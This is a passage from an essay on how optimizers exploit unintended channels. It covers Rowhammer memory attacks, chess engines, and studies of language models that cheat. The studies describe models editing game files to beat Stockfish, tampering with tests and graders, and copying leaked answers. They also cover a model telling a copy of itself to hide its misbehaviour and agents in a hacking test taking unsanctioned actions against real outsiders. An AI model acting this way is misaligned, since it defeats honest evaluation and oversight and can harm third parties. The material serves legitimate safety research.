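Other defences failed too. In *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses*, Gruss, Lipp and colleagues (2017) flipped bits by using a single row, although reading a single address had done nothing in the 2014 control experiment. They reported that even all the defences of the time combined were ineffective. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked DDR4 servers whose memory has error correction, extra stored bits that let the hardware detect and repair mistakes. The Hacker News' *RowHammer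 Attack* (2025) reports that Swiss researchers defeated the error correction built into DDR5 chips that same year with an attack called Phoenix.

A failed search is weak evidence that a coupling is harmless, especially if the search was designed for different hardware. In the tests described in *ρHammer* (2025), earlier tools flipped no bits on two recent generations of Intel processors, while the new tool flipped about 1,000 bits per minute on one and 2,300 on the other.

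### Graphics cards and the limits of error correction

*GPUHammer* (2025) was the first paper to show the effect on graphics cards, which have their own type of memory. It reports bit flips on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card. There were only about 16 per gigabyte, but that was enough to make an AI model on the card less accurate. Nvidia recommended turning on error correction.

In April 2026, three teams independently presented attacks that used flipped bits on a graphics card to take control of the whole computer. Two of the attacks required a particular hardware protection to be off, as it is by default on many machines. The third, *GPUBreach* (2026), worked with the protection on. Error correction stopped all three attacks because they flipped few bits.

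*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then explained why the numbers were so low. The earlier patterns opened decoy rows as often as the rows meant to cause flips, and the card merged many repeated requests into one. In the 2025 attack, the hammered row opened about once every 1.9 microseconds, or roughly 17,000 times in the 32 milliseconds before its next refresh. That was enough to flip a few bits, although it is only an eighth of the lowest threshold Kim and colleagues had measured on a different type of memory. With patterns fitted to the card's behaviour, Lin and colleagues raised the rate about 6.6 times, to some 110,000 openings in the same period, and counted about 7,000 times as many flips on the same model of card.

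This mattered because the error-correcting hardware can repair one wrong bit in a word of memory, but can detect two without being able to repair them. The cards appear to use 16-byte words. With F flips spread at random over W words, the expected number of words with two flips is about F²/2W. A gigabyte contains about 67 million such words, which gives the following results.

| Attack and card | Bit flips per gigabyte | Expected words with two flips, per gigabyte |
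|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer, A6000 | 16 | 0.000002 |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026), A6000 | 758 | 0.004 |
| GPUThor, A6000 | 114,488 | 98 |
| GPUThor, A5000 | 377,552 | 1,062 |

For the memory that Lin and colleagues actually hammered, on four models of card, the same formula predicts about 335 words with two flips. They found 387, plus two words with three flips, which error correction can miss altogether. Error correction therefore protected well against the first attack but poorly against the latest. Doubling the number of flips roughly quadruples the number of words the code cannot repair, so the defence weakened without anyone finding a flaw in the code itself.

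With error correction turned on, their A6000 had about one unrepairable error per hour, and each one made the card unusable until somebody reset it. They also showed that an ordinary user could gain full control of the system despite the error correction.

### How many computers are vulnerable

Most of these results come from laboratories, where researchers choose the hardware and can adjust their tools to it. To find out how well the attack works without these advantages, Heckel and colleagues handed out thousands of USB sticks with a program that ran the whole test automatically. They received 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers, and bits flipped on 93 of those computers. In the following table, "modules" are removable memory boards.

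| Test | Hardware | Share with bit flips |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 129 modules in a special test device | 85% |
| Seaborn and Dullien | 29 laptops | 52% |
| TRRespass | 42 DDR4 modules | 31% |
| Blacksmith | 40 DDR4 modules | 100% |
| Heckel and colleagues | 822 computers, mostly from volunteers | 11% |

The main obstacle was automation. To hammer a row, a tool usually has to know which addresses belong to neighbouring rows, and processor makers do not publish this. The program could work out the addresses in only 45% of the tests. Anyone modelling the coupling therefore has to repeat at least part of the work for each type of computer.

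The true share of vulnerable computers is probably higher than 11%. The program did not include the one tool then known to work on DDR5 and on many AMD systems, and it found no flips in any of the 83 tests on DDR5. Longer tests also found flips more often, in 4.7% of the three-hour tests, 10.6% of the eight-hour tests and 30.7% of the 60-hour tests. Some of this increase may come from the machines rather than the longer running time, because the 60-hour tests took place in the researchers' own computer rooms.

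However, an attacker must do more than flip a bit. The best DDR4 tools used a memory setting that a program normally needs special permissions to get, and the study did not include an attempt to take over any computer. Kaspersky's *Phoenix* explains that an attacker needs detailed knowledge of the target software, and that missing by a bit or two can crash the system. Heckel and colleagues nevertheless consider 10 to 20% of computers enough to interest real attackers.

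### Why criminals seem to leave it alone

According to *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (2025), nobody outside academic research is known to have used Rowhammer in an attack. The review covers 32 attack papers and finds that many overestimate attackers' abilities or assume unrealistic situations. A report from October 2026 also mentions no real incidents. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, because flipped bits leave no reliable trace for software to find. But if criminals were using the method widely, investigators would probably have caught someone by now.

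The computer scientists Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley studied a more general version of this puzzle in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). Most internet users neglect some precaution, yet most come to no harm in any given year. Florêncio and Herley argue that this is because an attack on many people has to be profitable on average. A few people may use their dog's name as their bank password, for example, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

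Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition as E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain over all attempts, including failures, and C is the cost, including the cost of finding suitable victims. Finding these victims can be the hardest part. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, he needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among the rest. If only 11% of the good targets also have memory prone to bit flips, and the attacker cannot test for this in advance, the sign must be about 4,400 times as common.

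Herley's figures also suggest that a criminal would gain little. Criminals could sell hacked computers for about $100 to $180 per thousand. Rowhammer works only if the attacker's program is already running on the computer, so the attacker already has much of what those buyers wanted. If full control doubled the price and flips occurred on 11% of the machines, an attacker who hammered a thousand of them would earn at most $11 to $20 extra. The prices are at least ten years old, but they would have to rise enormously to pay for adapting the attack to so many types of computer.

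Criminals have easier ways to gain the same control. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (April 2026) described malicious software in more than 50 apps in Google's Android store. The software used 22 methods of attack, all blocked by updates available since May 2021. Its makers could rely on people who had not updated their phones since then, so they had no reason to study the electrical properties of memory chips.

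Researchers work for different rewards. They study the coupling itself and publish when they find a new way to flip bits, so they would gain nothing from an old way into the same computer, however well it worked. The money is small. Google paid $600 for the GPUBreach findings, according to Хакер's *Новые Rowhammer-атаки работают против машин с видеокартами Nvidia* (2026). Three teams still developed attacks on graphics cards independently. The steady flow of new attacks is good evidence that the coupling is usable, but it does not show that anyone else would choose to use it.

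On many computers, then, Rowhammer meets every condition for exploitation except perhaps the last, that it yield more than the same effort would elsewhere. Whether it does depends on the attacker. A criminal who wants access to many ordinary computers would do better with stolen passwords and old software flaws. Someone renting time on a shared graphics card may have no easier way to reach another customer's data, and one successful attack there could be worth a great deal. Herley's profit condition doesn't apply to a government that wants one organization's secrets.

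Defenders cannot tell in advance which attackers they will face, so they already give up memory and speed to guard against the coupling. Sims estimates in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that error correction takes up about 6% of the memory on Nvidia's cards and makes them roughly 10% slower. *Loaded Dice* (Woo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest defence for DDR5, which counts how often each row opens. This defence needs extra space on the chip and slows the memory down, and manufacturers are free to leave it out. Antipov (2026) reports in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки* that AMD slowed down DDR5 memory in October 2026 to guard against an attack that no criminal is known to have tried.

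## Chess engines confined to the board and language models that are not

An optimizer can exploit a coupling only if it has some way to act on it, and greater optimization power does not provide one. A chess engine may examine millions of positions before a move, but it does nothing except play chess. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, usually plays far worse but can also type commands on a computer. Some language models have beaten a strong engine by changing the game's files instead of playing.

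### How AlphaZero searches

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a DeepMind engine that learned chess by playing against itself, starting with random moves and knowing only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The program runs a search before each move.

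1. Starting from the current position, play out a line of moves in simulation. Prefer moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that the search has rarely tried.
2. At the end of the line, take the network's estimate of the result. If the game is over there, take the result that the rules give.
3. Use this value to update the average for every move along the line.
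4. After many repetitions, play the move that the search tried most often.

The network assigns a probability to each of 4,672 moves, one for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 kinds of movement. The program then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero. When a training game ends, the program scores the final position by the rules. It then adjusts the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices.

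AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, with 800 simulations before each move. Even at only 50 moves per game, counting both sides, that would be about 1.8 trillion simulations. The trained engine examined 80,000 positions per second, or 4.8 million in the minute it had for each move. In 100 games against Stockfish, an engine that plays far better than any human, it won 28 and drew 72. AlphaZero also played better when it had more time per move.

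### Which condition fails

AlphaZero runs on a real computer, so its games are coupled to the rest of the world. Anyone who could edit the file that records the position could win at once, so the first of the four conditions holds. The second condition fails for this coupling, and for most of Yudkowsky's ways to win at chess, because the engine can only output legal moves.

Legal moves could still trigger a few outside effects. Suppose the opponent's program crashed whenever a knight reached a certain square. AlphaZero could move a knight there, but its search would not favour the move for causing a crash, because both players in its simulations are AlphaZero and neither crashes. The third condition therefore fails for every coupling outside the rules, including those a legal move could use. The fourth fails too, because a coupling that never enters the score cannot improve it.

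The match between AlphaZero and Stockfish included a link of this kind, because Stockfish's evaluation could end a game before checkmate. Stockfish resigned when that evaluation had put it nine pawns behind for ten moves in a row, and AlphaZero could bring this about only by playing well.

A chess engine that searched a thousand times as many positions would still be confined to the board, because it would have the same 4,672 moves and the same scoring rule. AlphaZero's training ran roughly seven million simulations for every measurement Thompson's search made on a real chip, but it could not have found a physical effect like the one his circuit relied on.

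A chess engine is confined to the rules as programmed. If a bug let pawns capture straight ahead, the search would soon use it, because the bug would affect both the simulations and the score. If the developers trained an engine on the results of real matches, a move that crashed the opposing program would earn a win, and the third condition would hold.

### Language models told to beat Stockfish

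In February 2025, Palisade Research, a California organization that studies AI systems' offensive capabilities, published *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. Specification gaming means meeting the literal wording of a task without doing what its author wanted. In programming tasks, people usually call it reward hacking.

The researchers told each language model to win against Stockfish, which none of the models could do by playing. The model played Black and entered its moves by typing commands on a computer that also held the game's files. It could write its reasoning in a text box that the researchers could read. According to TIME, Palisade ran hundreds of games with each of seven models between 10 January and 13 February.

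OpenAI's o1-preview tried to change the game in 37% of its runs and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models (o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and QwQ-32B-Preview) did not try unless the researchers gave them hints. In one losing game, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It then altered the stored position, and Stockfish resigned. Other attempts interfered with the opponent's program. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some used Stockfish to choose the moves.

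These percentages are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, told TIME that companies often change their models without telling users. Palisade left out the higher rates from early tests of o1-preview because they later fell, possibly after OpenAI tightened the model's safeguards. R1's figure is probably too low, because heavy demand made the service unstable and gave the model less time to think. A later OpenAI model, o3, changed the game in 88% of runs, according to *Every Model Cheats* (2026).

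Klein reports in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?* that attempts became more common when the instructions called Stockfish powerful. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never tried under the original wording, but both tried in more than two thirds of games when the researchers described Stockfish as exceptionally strong and immune to confusion.

The models did not need a long search to find these routes. When Palisade asked language models in words how they would win against an engine, several suggested the same kinds of trick. Most of the search had already happened during training, as with the learned model for radio components. A player with far less search than AlphaZero could therefore use a coupling that AlphaZero could not.

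### Inability or invitation

The models may have left the board because they could not win on it, as the fourth condition suggests. About one in six of o1-preview's attempts to win off the board succeeded, which is much better than its chance of beating Stockfish at chess. Against an opponent it could beat half the time, the same attempt would lower its chance of winning, unless it could go back to playing after a failure.

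This cannot be the whole explanation. An optimizer with knowledge of the trick and no goal but winning would have tried it in every game against Stockfish. But o1-preview did not try it in most games, and o1, a more capable model, never did. OpenAI may have trained o1 not to use such tricks, or o1 may have interpreted the task differently.

Critics put more weight on the instructions. In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López quotes the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who objects to calling it "cheating" when a model solves its task with the moves available to it, which here included rewriting the board. López adds that the researchers had not told the models to make only legal moves, and that breaking an explicit rule would have been a more serious finding.

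This criticism has some force because Palisade's standard instructions told the models to look around the computer before playing, and nothing protected the files. Editing a saved position is also normal work for a programmer, such as when testing whether an engine resigns correctly. But nearly everyone who asks for a win at chess means a win under the rules, which appear many times in the models' training text. Even without the instruction to look around, o3 still changed the game in some runs.

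The argument about couplings depends little on whether the models cheated. In Bergstrom's description, too, they could do more than make chess moves, and an analysis that treats the game as chess alone omits those other actions. The disagreement does affect the remedy, because stating the rules should stop the behaviour if the instructions caused it. If the models went outside the game because they could not win at chess, the experimenter may also have to remove their access to the files.

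### Repetitions with models from 2026

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested nine recent models on chess and Go, among many other tasks. In these games, each model started from a favourable position against another language model, and the instructions made clear that it should rely on its own play. A file about the opponent showed how to reach a game engine. Calling the engine counted as cheating, but finding the file did not.

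| Model | Games in which it tried to use the engine |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |

Models can therefore behave this way even when the game is not hopeless. But an engine would help even from a good position. If a model would win 70% of such games alone and nearly all of them with the engine, the fourth condition still holds. The low rates are also hard to interpret. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro never called the engine, yet it cheated in every run in five of the other nine categories.

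The results also depended on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its files and tools. When Phan and colleagues replaced each company's own harness with a general one, Muse Spark's rate in the board games rose from 50% to 94% and GPT-6 Astra's from 25% to 57.5%, but Kimi K3's fell from 31% to 14%. The fourth condition alone does not explain these changes, because the games and the models were the same.

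A separate chess experiment changed one sentence of another researcher's instructions, from asking models to beat the best current chess algorithms to asking them to show their chess ability with other players. Cheating fell sharply. This supports the critics, since someone asked to beat the best algorithms could reasonably think that using one is allowed. But the new sentence also makes the opponent sound weaker, which could also explain the drop.

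In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had five models play the word-guessing game Wordle and two puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle. The models had access to a file system that contained a hidden solution and a bug they could exploit. The researchers set five levels of difficulty by allowing fewer guesses, adding discs or shuffling the tiles more. For most models and games, use of the hidden solution or the bug rose steadily with difficulty. The same shortcuts were available at every level, so their presence alone cannot explain the rise. The evidence is rough because each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, which leaves a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

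The same study found that explicitly forbidding such shortcuts reduced their use in every model but did not end it. Telling models that their existence depended on winning made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models used the shortcuts less. In a series of Wordle games with a shared memory, a model often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but almost always used it again after the first time. This fits the idea that finding a coupling takes most of the effort and using it takes very little.

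Roth and colleagues also described the opponent in two-player games as very weak, very capable or cutting-edge. For most models, this changed the rate by less than one standard error. Palisade had found a much larger effect of wording, but with older models and an opponent that was unbeatable. In the two-player games, the opponent was another copy of the same model regardless of the description.

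The results for o3 suggest that these rates are not fixed traits of a model. o3 changed the game in 88% of Palisade's runs, but in eight two-player games that Roth and colleagues tested, it never read or altered its opponent's instructions. It won about 40% of those games by ordinary play. That agrees with the fourth condition, but reading the opponent's instructions also gives a smaller advantage than rewriting the board.

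### A test with a beatable opponent

A better experiment could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the computer, the files and the available tricks the same, and varying only the opponent's strength and whether the instructions state the rules. The tools for this exist, since Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues have ranked more than 50 language models by their games against an opponent that moves at random, and tested some of them against an engine with adjustable skill. An experimenter could first measure how often each model wins at each skill level without access to the files, and then repeat the games with access.

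| Opponent | Instructions | Attempts if models leave because they cannot win | Attempts if the set-up invites them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbeatable | Win | Many | Many |
| Easily beaten | Win | Few | Many |
| Unbeatable | Win using legal moves only | Many | Few |
| Easily beaten | Win using legal moves only | Few | Few |

The Palisade study's main comparison belongs in the first row, where both explanations predict the same result. The second and third rows can distinguish them. The second row needs an opponent weak enough that the model wins nearly every game by ordinary play, because otherwise the trick would still improve its chances. An opponent that plays random moves might be weak enough for the better models.

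If both explanations are partly right, attempts should become less common against weaker opponents and when the instructions state the rules. The puzzle results fit this prediction, since use of the shortcuts rose with difficulty and fell when the instructions forbade them.

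## Coding agents and the programs that grade them

The language models that edited a chess position could do so because the game's files were on the computer they were using. Models that write software nearly always have this kind of access. A *coding agent* is a language model with tools to read files, edit them and run commands until it considers a task finished. Another program, the *grader*, then runs the agent's code and scores it, usually by checking whether it passes tests.

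Designers treat the code and the grader as separate, assuming that the score depends only on how well the code works, but the two often run on the same computer. The tests may sit in a folder that the agent can open, or the grader may time the code with a clock that the code can change. Many tasks also come from bugs that programmers have fixed, and the project's history may still contain the fix.

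Like the bribe in Yudkowsky's chess game, these couplings need no precise adjustment, since an agent that opens a file of answers gets the whole benefit at once. People usually ignore them because they don't help a programmer who wants working code.

Developers also use graders in *reinforcement learning*, where a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A flaw in a grader can therefore affect how the model generally behaves, as well as its score on one task.

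### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Graphics cards do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Each basic operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, runs as a small program called a kernel. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's cards in a language called CUDA. Fast kernels save time and electricity, but writing them takes deep expertise. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented a system from the Japanese startup Sakana AI that was meant to write them automatically. Language models translated operations from PyTorch, a widely used AI library, into CUDA, and an evolutionary search improved the results.

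Sakana claimed that some of its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Four days after the paper's date, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of them were bogus. A Twitter user had found that the system was exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluation program. In a number of cases, this flaw let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a flaw of this type in a similar set of tasks. Suppose a grader computes the correct answer with PyTorch, runs the new kernel, and then reads the kernel's output from memory. If that part of memory still holds the correct answer, a kernel that does nothing will pass.

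Such a kernel also finishes almost instantly, so it ranks above every kernel that does the computation when the ranking is by speed. A search can exploit this without any information about how the grader works. It only has to produce one such kernel by chance and keep it because of its score, much as Thompson's search did with the physical effects in his chip.

Arithmetic can catch some of these false results. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers in the standard way takes about 137 billion operations. A card that can do 100 trillion operations per second needs at least 1.4 milliseconds, so a kernel that seems to finish in 0.1 milliseconds must have skipped most of the work.

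Sakana apologized and said it had made its evaluation program more robust. Its statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, adds that the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and promises a revised paper. A kernel that skips the work is easier to write than a fast one and appears faster, so the unintended route gave the search a better score for less effort, though the resulting kernels were useless to anyone who wanted to run them.

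### Tests that honest code cannot pass

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models were reward hacking on its programming tasks. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite one of its examples, in which models tampered with the clock function that the grader relied on. Other models found leaked solutions or copied the grader's answers, according to Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*

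It often takes a person a long time to decide whether a run was a cheat. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by building tasks that honest code cannot pass. They took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming puzzles, and SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from large public projects, and changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions. For example, the description might imply that the answer is 2 while the test accepts only 3. They told the agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a contradiction. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions.

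OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with two tests that contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the short puzzles with one wrong test.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on puzzles with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest ones, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was much weaker on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%.

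Honest work always scores zero on these tasks, so the fourth condition holds for any agent that only maximizes its score. The agents tested did not behave purely that way. When Zhong and colleagues let them end a run by handing the task back to a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Many of these cheats therefore happened when the agent had no accepted way to give up. The option made much less difference for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

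Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks, because they use tests to find their own mistakes. Letting agents read but not edit the tests preserved their performance on those tasks, but they could still write code that recognized a particular test and gave the expected answer.

### Tasks that honest code can pass

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examines what agents do when an honest solution exists. The tasks resemble ordinary technical work, such as searching server logs or speeding up a program. The grader recomputes the correct result where the agent cannot reach it, and a separate program checks the record of each run for shortcuts. The 13 models tested took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model, far below GPT-5's rate on the impossible SWE-bench tasks.

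In one task, an agent had to extract certain entries from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. An o3 agent found a file of precomputed answers that the grader used and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed access to that file, the agent solved the task honestly. It got the same score either way, so the shortcut only saved effort.

Rates are much higher on tasks based on published bug fixes. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran three freely available models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 such tasks, and DeepSWE, which has 113 newly written ones. The same three models then read the record of each run and voted on whether the agent had tried to obtain the solution instead of working it out. With internet access, the agents tried to obtain the solution in 61% to 90% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual and 56% to 89% on DeepSWE.

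These percentages depend on a broad definition of a shortcut. Ludwig and colleagues include code that a model reconstructs from its training, while Gui treats such recall as honest work. The votes also contain some errors, since they agreed with human readers about attempts in 87.8% of the cases people checked.

Gui tested nine models on 20 hard tasks from Linux and two other large projects. The agents had no network connection, and Gui had removed every later version of the code from the project's history, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model still searched for one. On the ten tasks from the two smaller projects, both MiniMax models searched on nine, while Kimi K2.7 Code did so on only one. That one may not count, because the task was to repair a build system, and Gui accepts that checking the installed software is a normal part of such a repair.

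### A time horizon of 11 hours or more than 270

If an agent can obtain answers without doing the work, its score no longer measures its ability. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats.

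The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on this choice. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

| How METR counts runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
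| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Excluding the runs with cheating does not resolve this uncertainty, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the model. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, so it relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

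Counting every cheat as a failure can underestimate a model, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting cheats as successes measures how well the model finds flaws in METR's tests. Neither figure measures how long a task the model could complete if it worked as intended.

### Difficulty, capability and training

Task difficulty has the most consistent evidence of the possible influences on these rates. Thaman made a harder version of each task with more data, tighter limits and extra checks, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 steps instead of 12, and the rate of shortcuts rose in all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3. Gui likewise saw few attempts at shortcuts on easy tasks, and Roth and colleagues found the same trend in puzzle games. Agents are thus more likely to take a shortcut when the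 intended solution becomes longer or less certain to work, as the fourth condition suggests.

The effect of capability is less clear. On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues generally saw more cheating from more capable models, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern when they asked agents to build whole programs, from a small parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of single features, but not tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but the weaker models failed more of the hidden ones.

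Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates a reward-hacking gap, but it also includes honest failures, because a program whose parts work separately and fail together may just be badly written. In one clear case of cheating, an agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. The largest gaps grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

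Both results can be right, because a more capable model can find more shortcuts but needs them less on any given task. If developers then give better models harder tasks, those models will need shortcuts more again.

Training gives agents both the skill to find shortcuts and the habit of looking for them. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The exploit rate rose by between 32% and 170%. Averaged by type of task, it rose by 301% in coding tasks and 43% in others, perhaps because much of the training had used code. Thaman found a larger difference between two DeepSeek models built on the same base. The one trained mainly by reinforcement learning took shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other, but the rest of their later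 training also differed.

Developers sometimes notice this during training. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which a fairly small model's score on a coding benchmark rose by 20% over one weekend to about 64%, which would have put it in first place. Its scores on other benchmarks did not jump in the same way, and the company traced the improvement to a reward hack.

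More training does not always have this effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports many attempts to train the behaviour into two small models with reinforcement learning. The models learned it very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. This makes sense, because training can only reinforce exploits that a model at least occasionally finds.

Developers can also train models not to take shortcuts, so a low rate doesn't prove that a model is weak or had little reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on Thaman's standard tasks, and both solved more than 86% of them. On the harder versions, their shortcut rates were 1.8% and 1.2%. Thaman suggests that their training suppresses shortcuts only while honest solutions remain manageable. The rate rose for all 13 models, but the increases for these two are small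 enough to be chance.

A single model can look quite different in two studies. Gui found essentially no attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, but Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that 63% of that model's successful runs on another benchmark, at its "Max" setting, had retrieved a published fix. Jain's study comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool, and its agents could reach the project's history and the internet, while Gui's could not. One possible explanation is that the model uses an available answer but does not hunt for one that is missing, though the studies also used different tasks and software.

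A falling rate could also mean that models have learned to hide what they do, and a study that counts detected cheating cannot distinguish this from successful training. OpenAI's incident reports on GPT-5.6 Sol include attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, and says it might worry more if later models showed much less of it.

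### The UK institute's 122 runs

Coding agents with internet access can affect more than the grader. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found this in July 2026 when it gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions outside the test that were directed at real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

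The remaining 112 runs, or 92%, had no such actions. The ten that did were unevenly spread among the models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive. It gave the agents open internet access, turned off the developers' misuse filters, and did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a set-up mistake also led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The public cannot use the models in this configuration.

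The 92% is good evidence that most agents don't take a route to the outside world just because it is open, even with the filters off. It is weak evidence about ordinary use, where the filters are on and people seldom set hacking challenges. The numbers for single models are also imprecise. Zero cases in 44 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, so the five other models may not differ from GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not fully independent either, because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

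An action that is unlikely in one run can be likely to occur at least once in a series of tests. If each run had an independent 8% chance of such an action, the chance of at least one in 50 runs would be about 98%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one action can do, which the rate does not measure.

The mistaken belief that the challenge was unsolvable would explain some of the behaviour through the fourth condition. But AISI says that in some runs, agents acted this way even though they had the instructions needed to solve it as intended.

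That same month, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another hacking evaluation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked.

### When honest work would have done as well

Ludwig and colleagues also repeated every test with an added instruction to work out the solution independently. Shortcut attempts fell to 9–14% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual and 1–10% on DeepSWE. Comparing pass rates with and without this instruction gives an estimate of how much the shortcuts raised them. The figures below are averages over the three models.

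| Benchmark | Internet | Runs with attempts, usual instructions | Pass rate, usual instructions | Pass rate, told to work independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | On | 78.5% | 86.0% | 75.2% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Off | 77.7% | 74.4% | 75.7% |
| DeepSWE | On | 73.1% | 57.4% | 54.8% |
| DeepSWE | Off | 72.3% | 54.0% | 56.1% |

The shortcuts clearly raised the score only in the first row, where the agents could look up published fixes. The gain there was about 11 percentage points. In the other rows, the agents did about as well when they worked independently. Yet under the usual instructions, they tried shortcuts in over 70% of runs in every row.

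Even in the first row, most of the shortcuts were unnecessary. With the usual instructions, GLM-5.3-Flash passed 63.9% of its runs with help from a shortcut and 23.8% without, for a total of 87.7%. When told to work independently, it passed 72.4% without help, an increase of 48.6 points. Independent work therefore replaced about three quarters of the 63.9 points that had involved shortcuts, and the same calculation gives similar results for the other two models. This assumes that the added instruction did not change how well the models program, and that the judges detected shortcuts equally well in both conditions.

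Thaman's results support the same conclusion. Restricting file access and protecting the grader reduced shortcuts from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. The share of tasks solved fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the shortcuts had added almost nothing to it. Not all of the runs with blocked shortcuts became honest successes, because some of those shortcuts had produced made-up results that failed the hidden check anyway.

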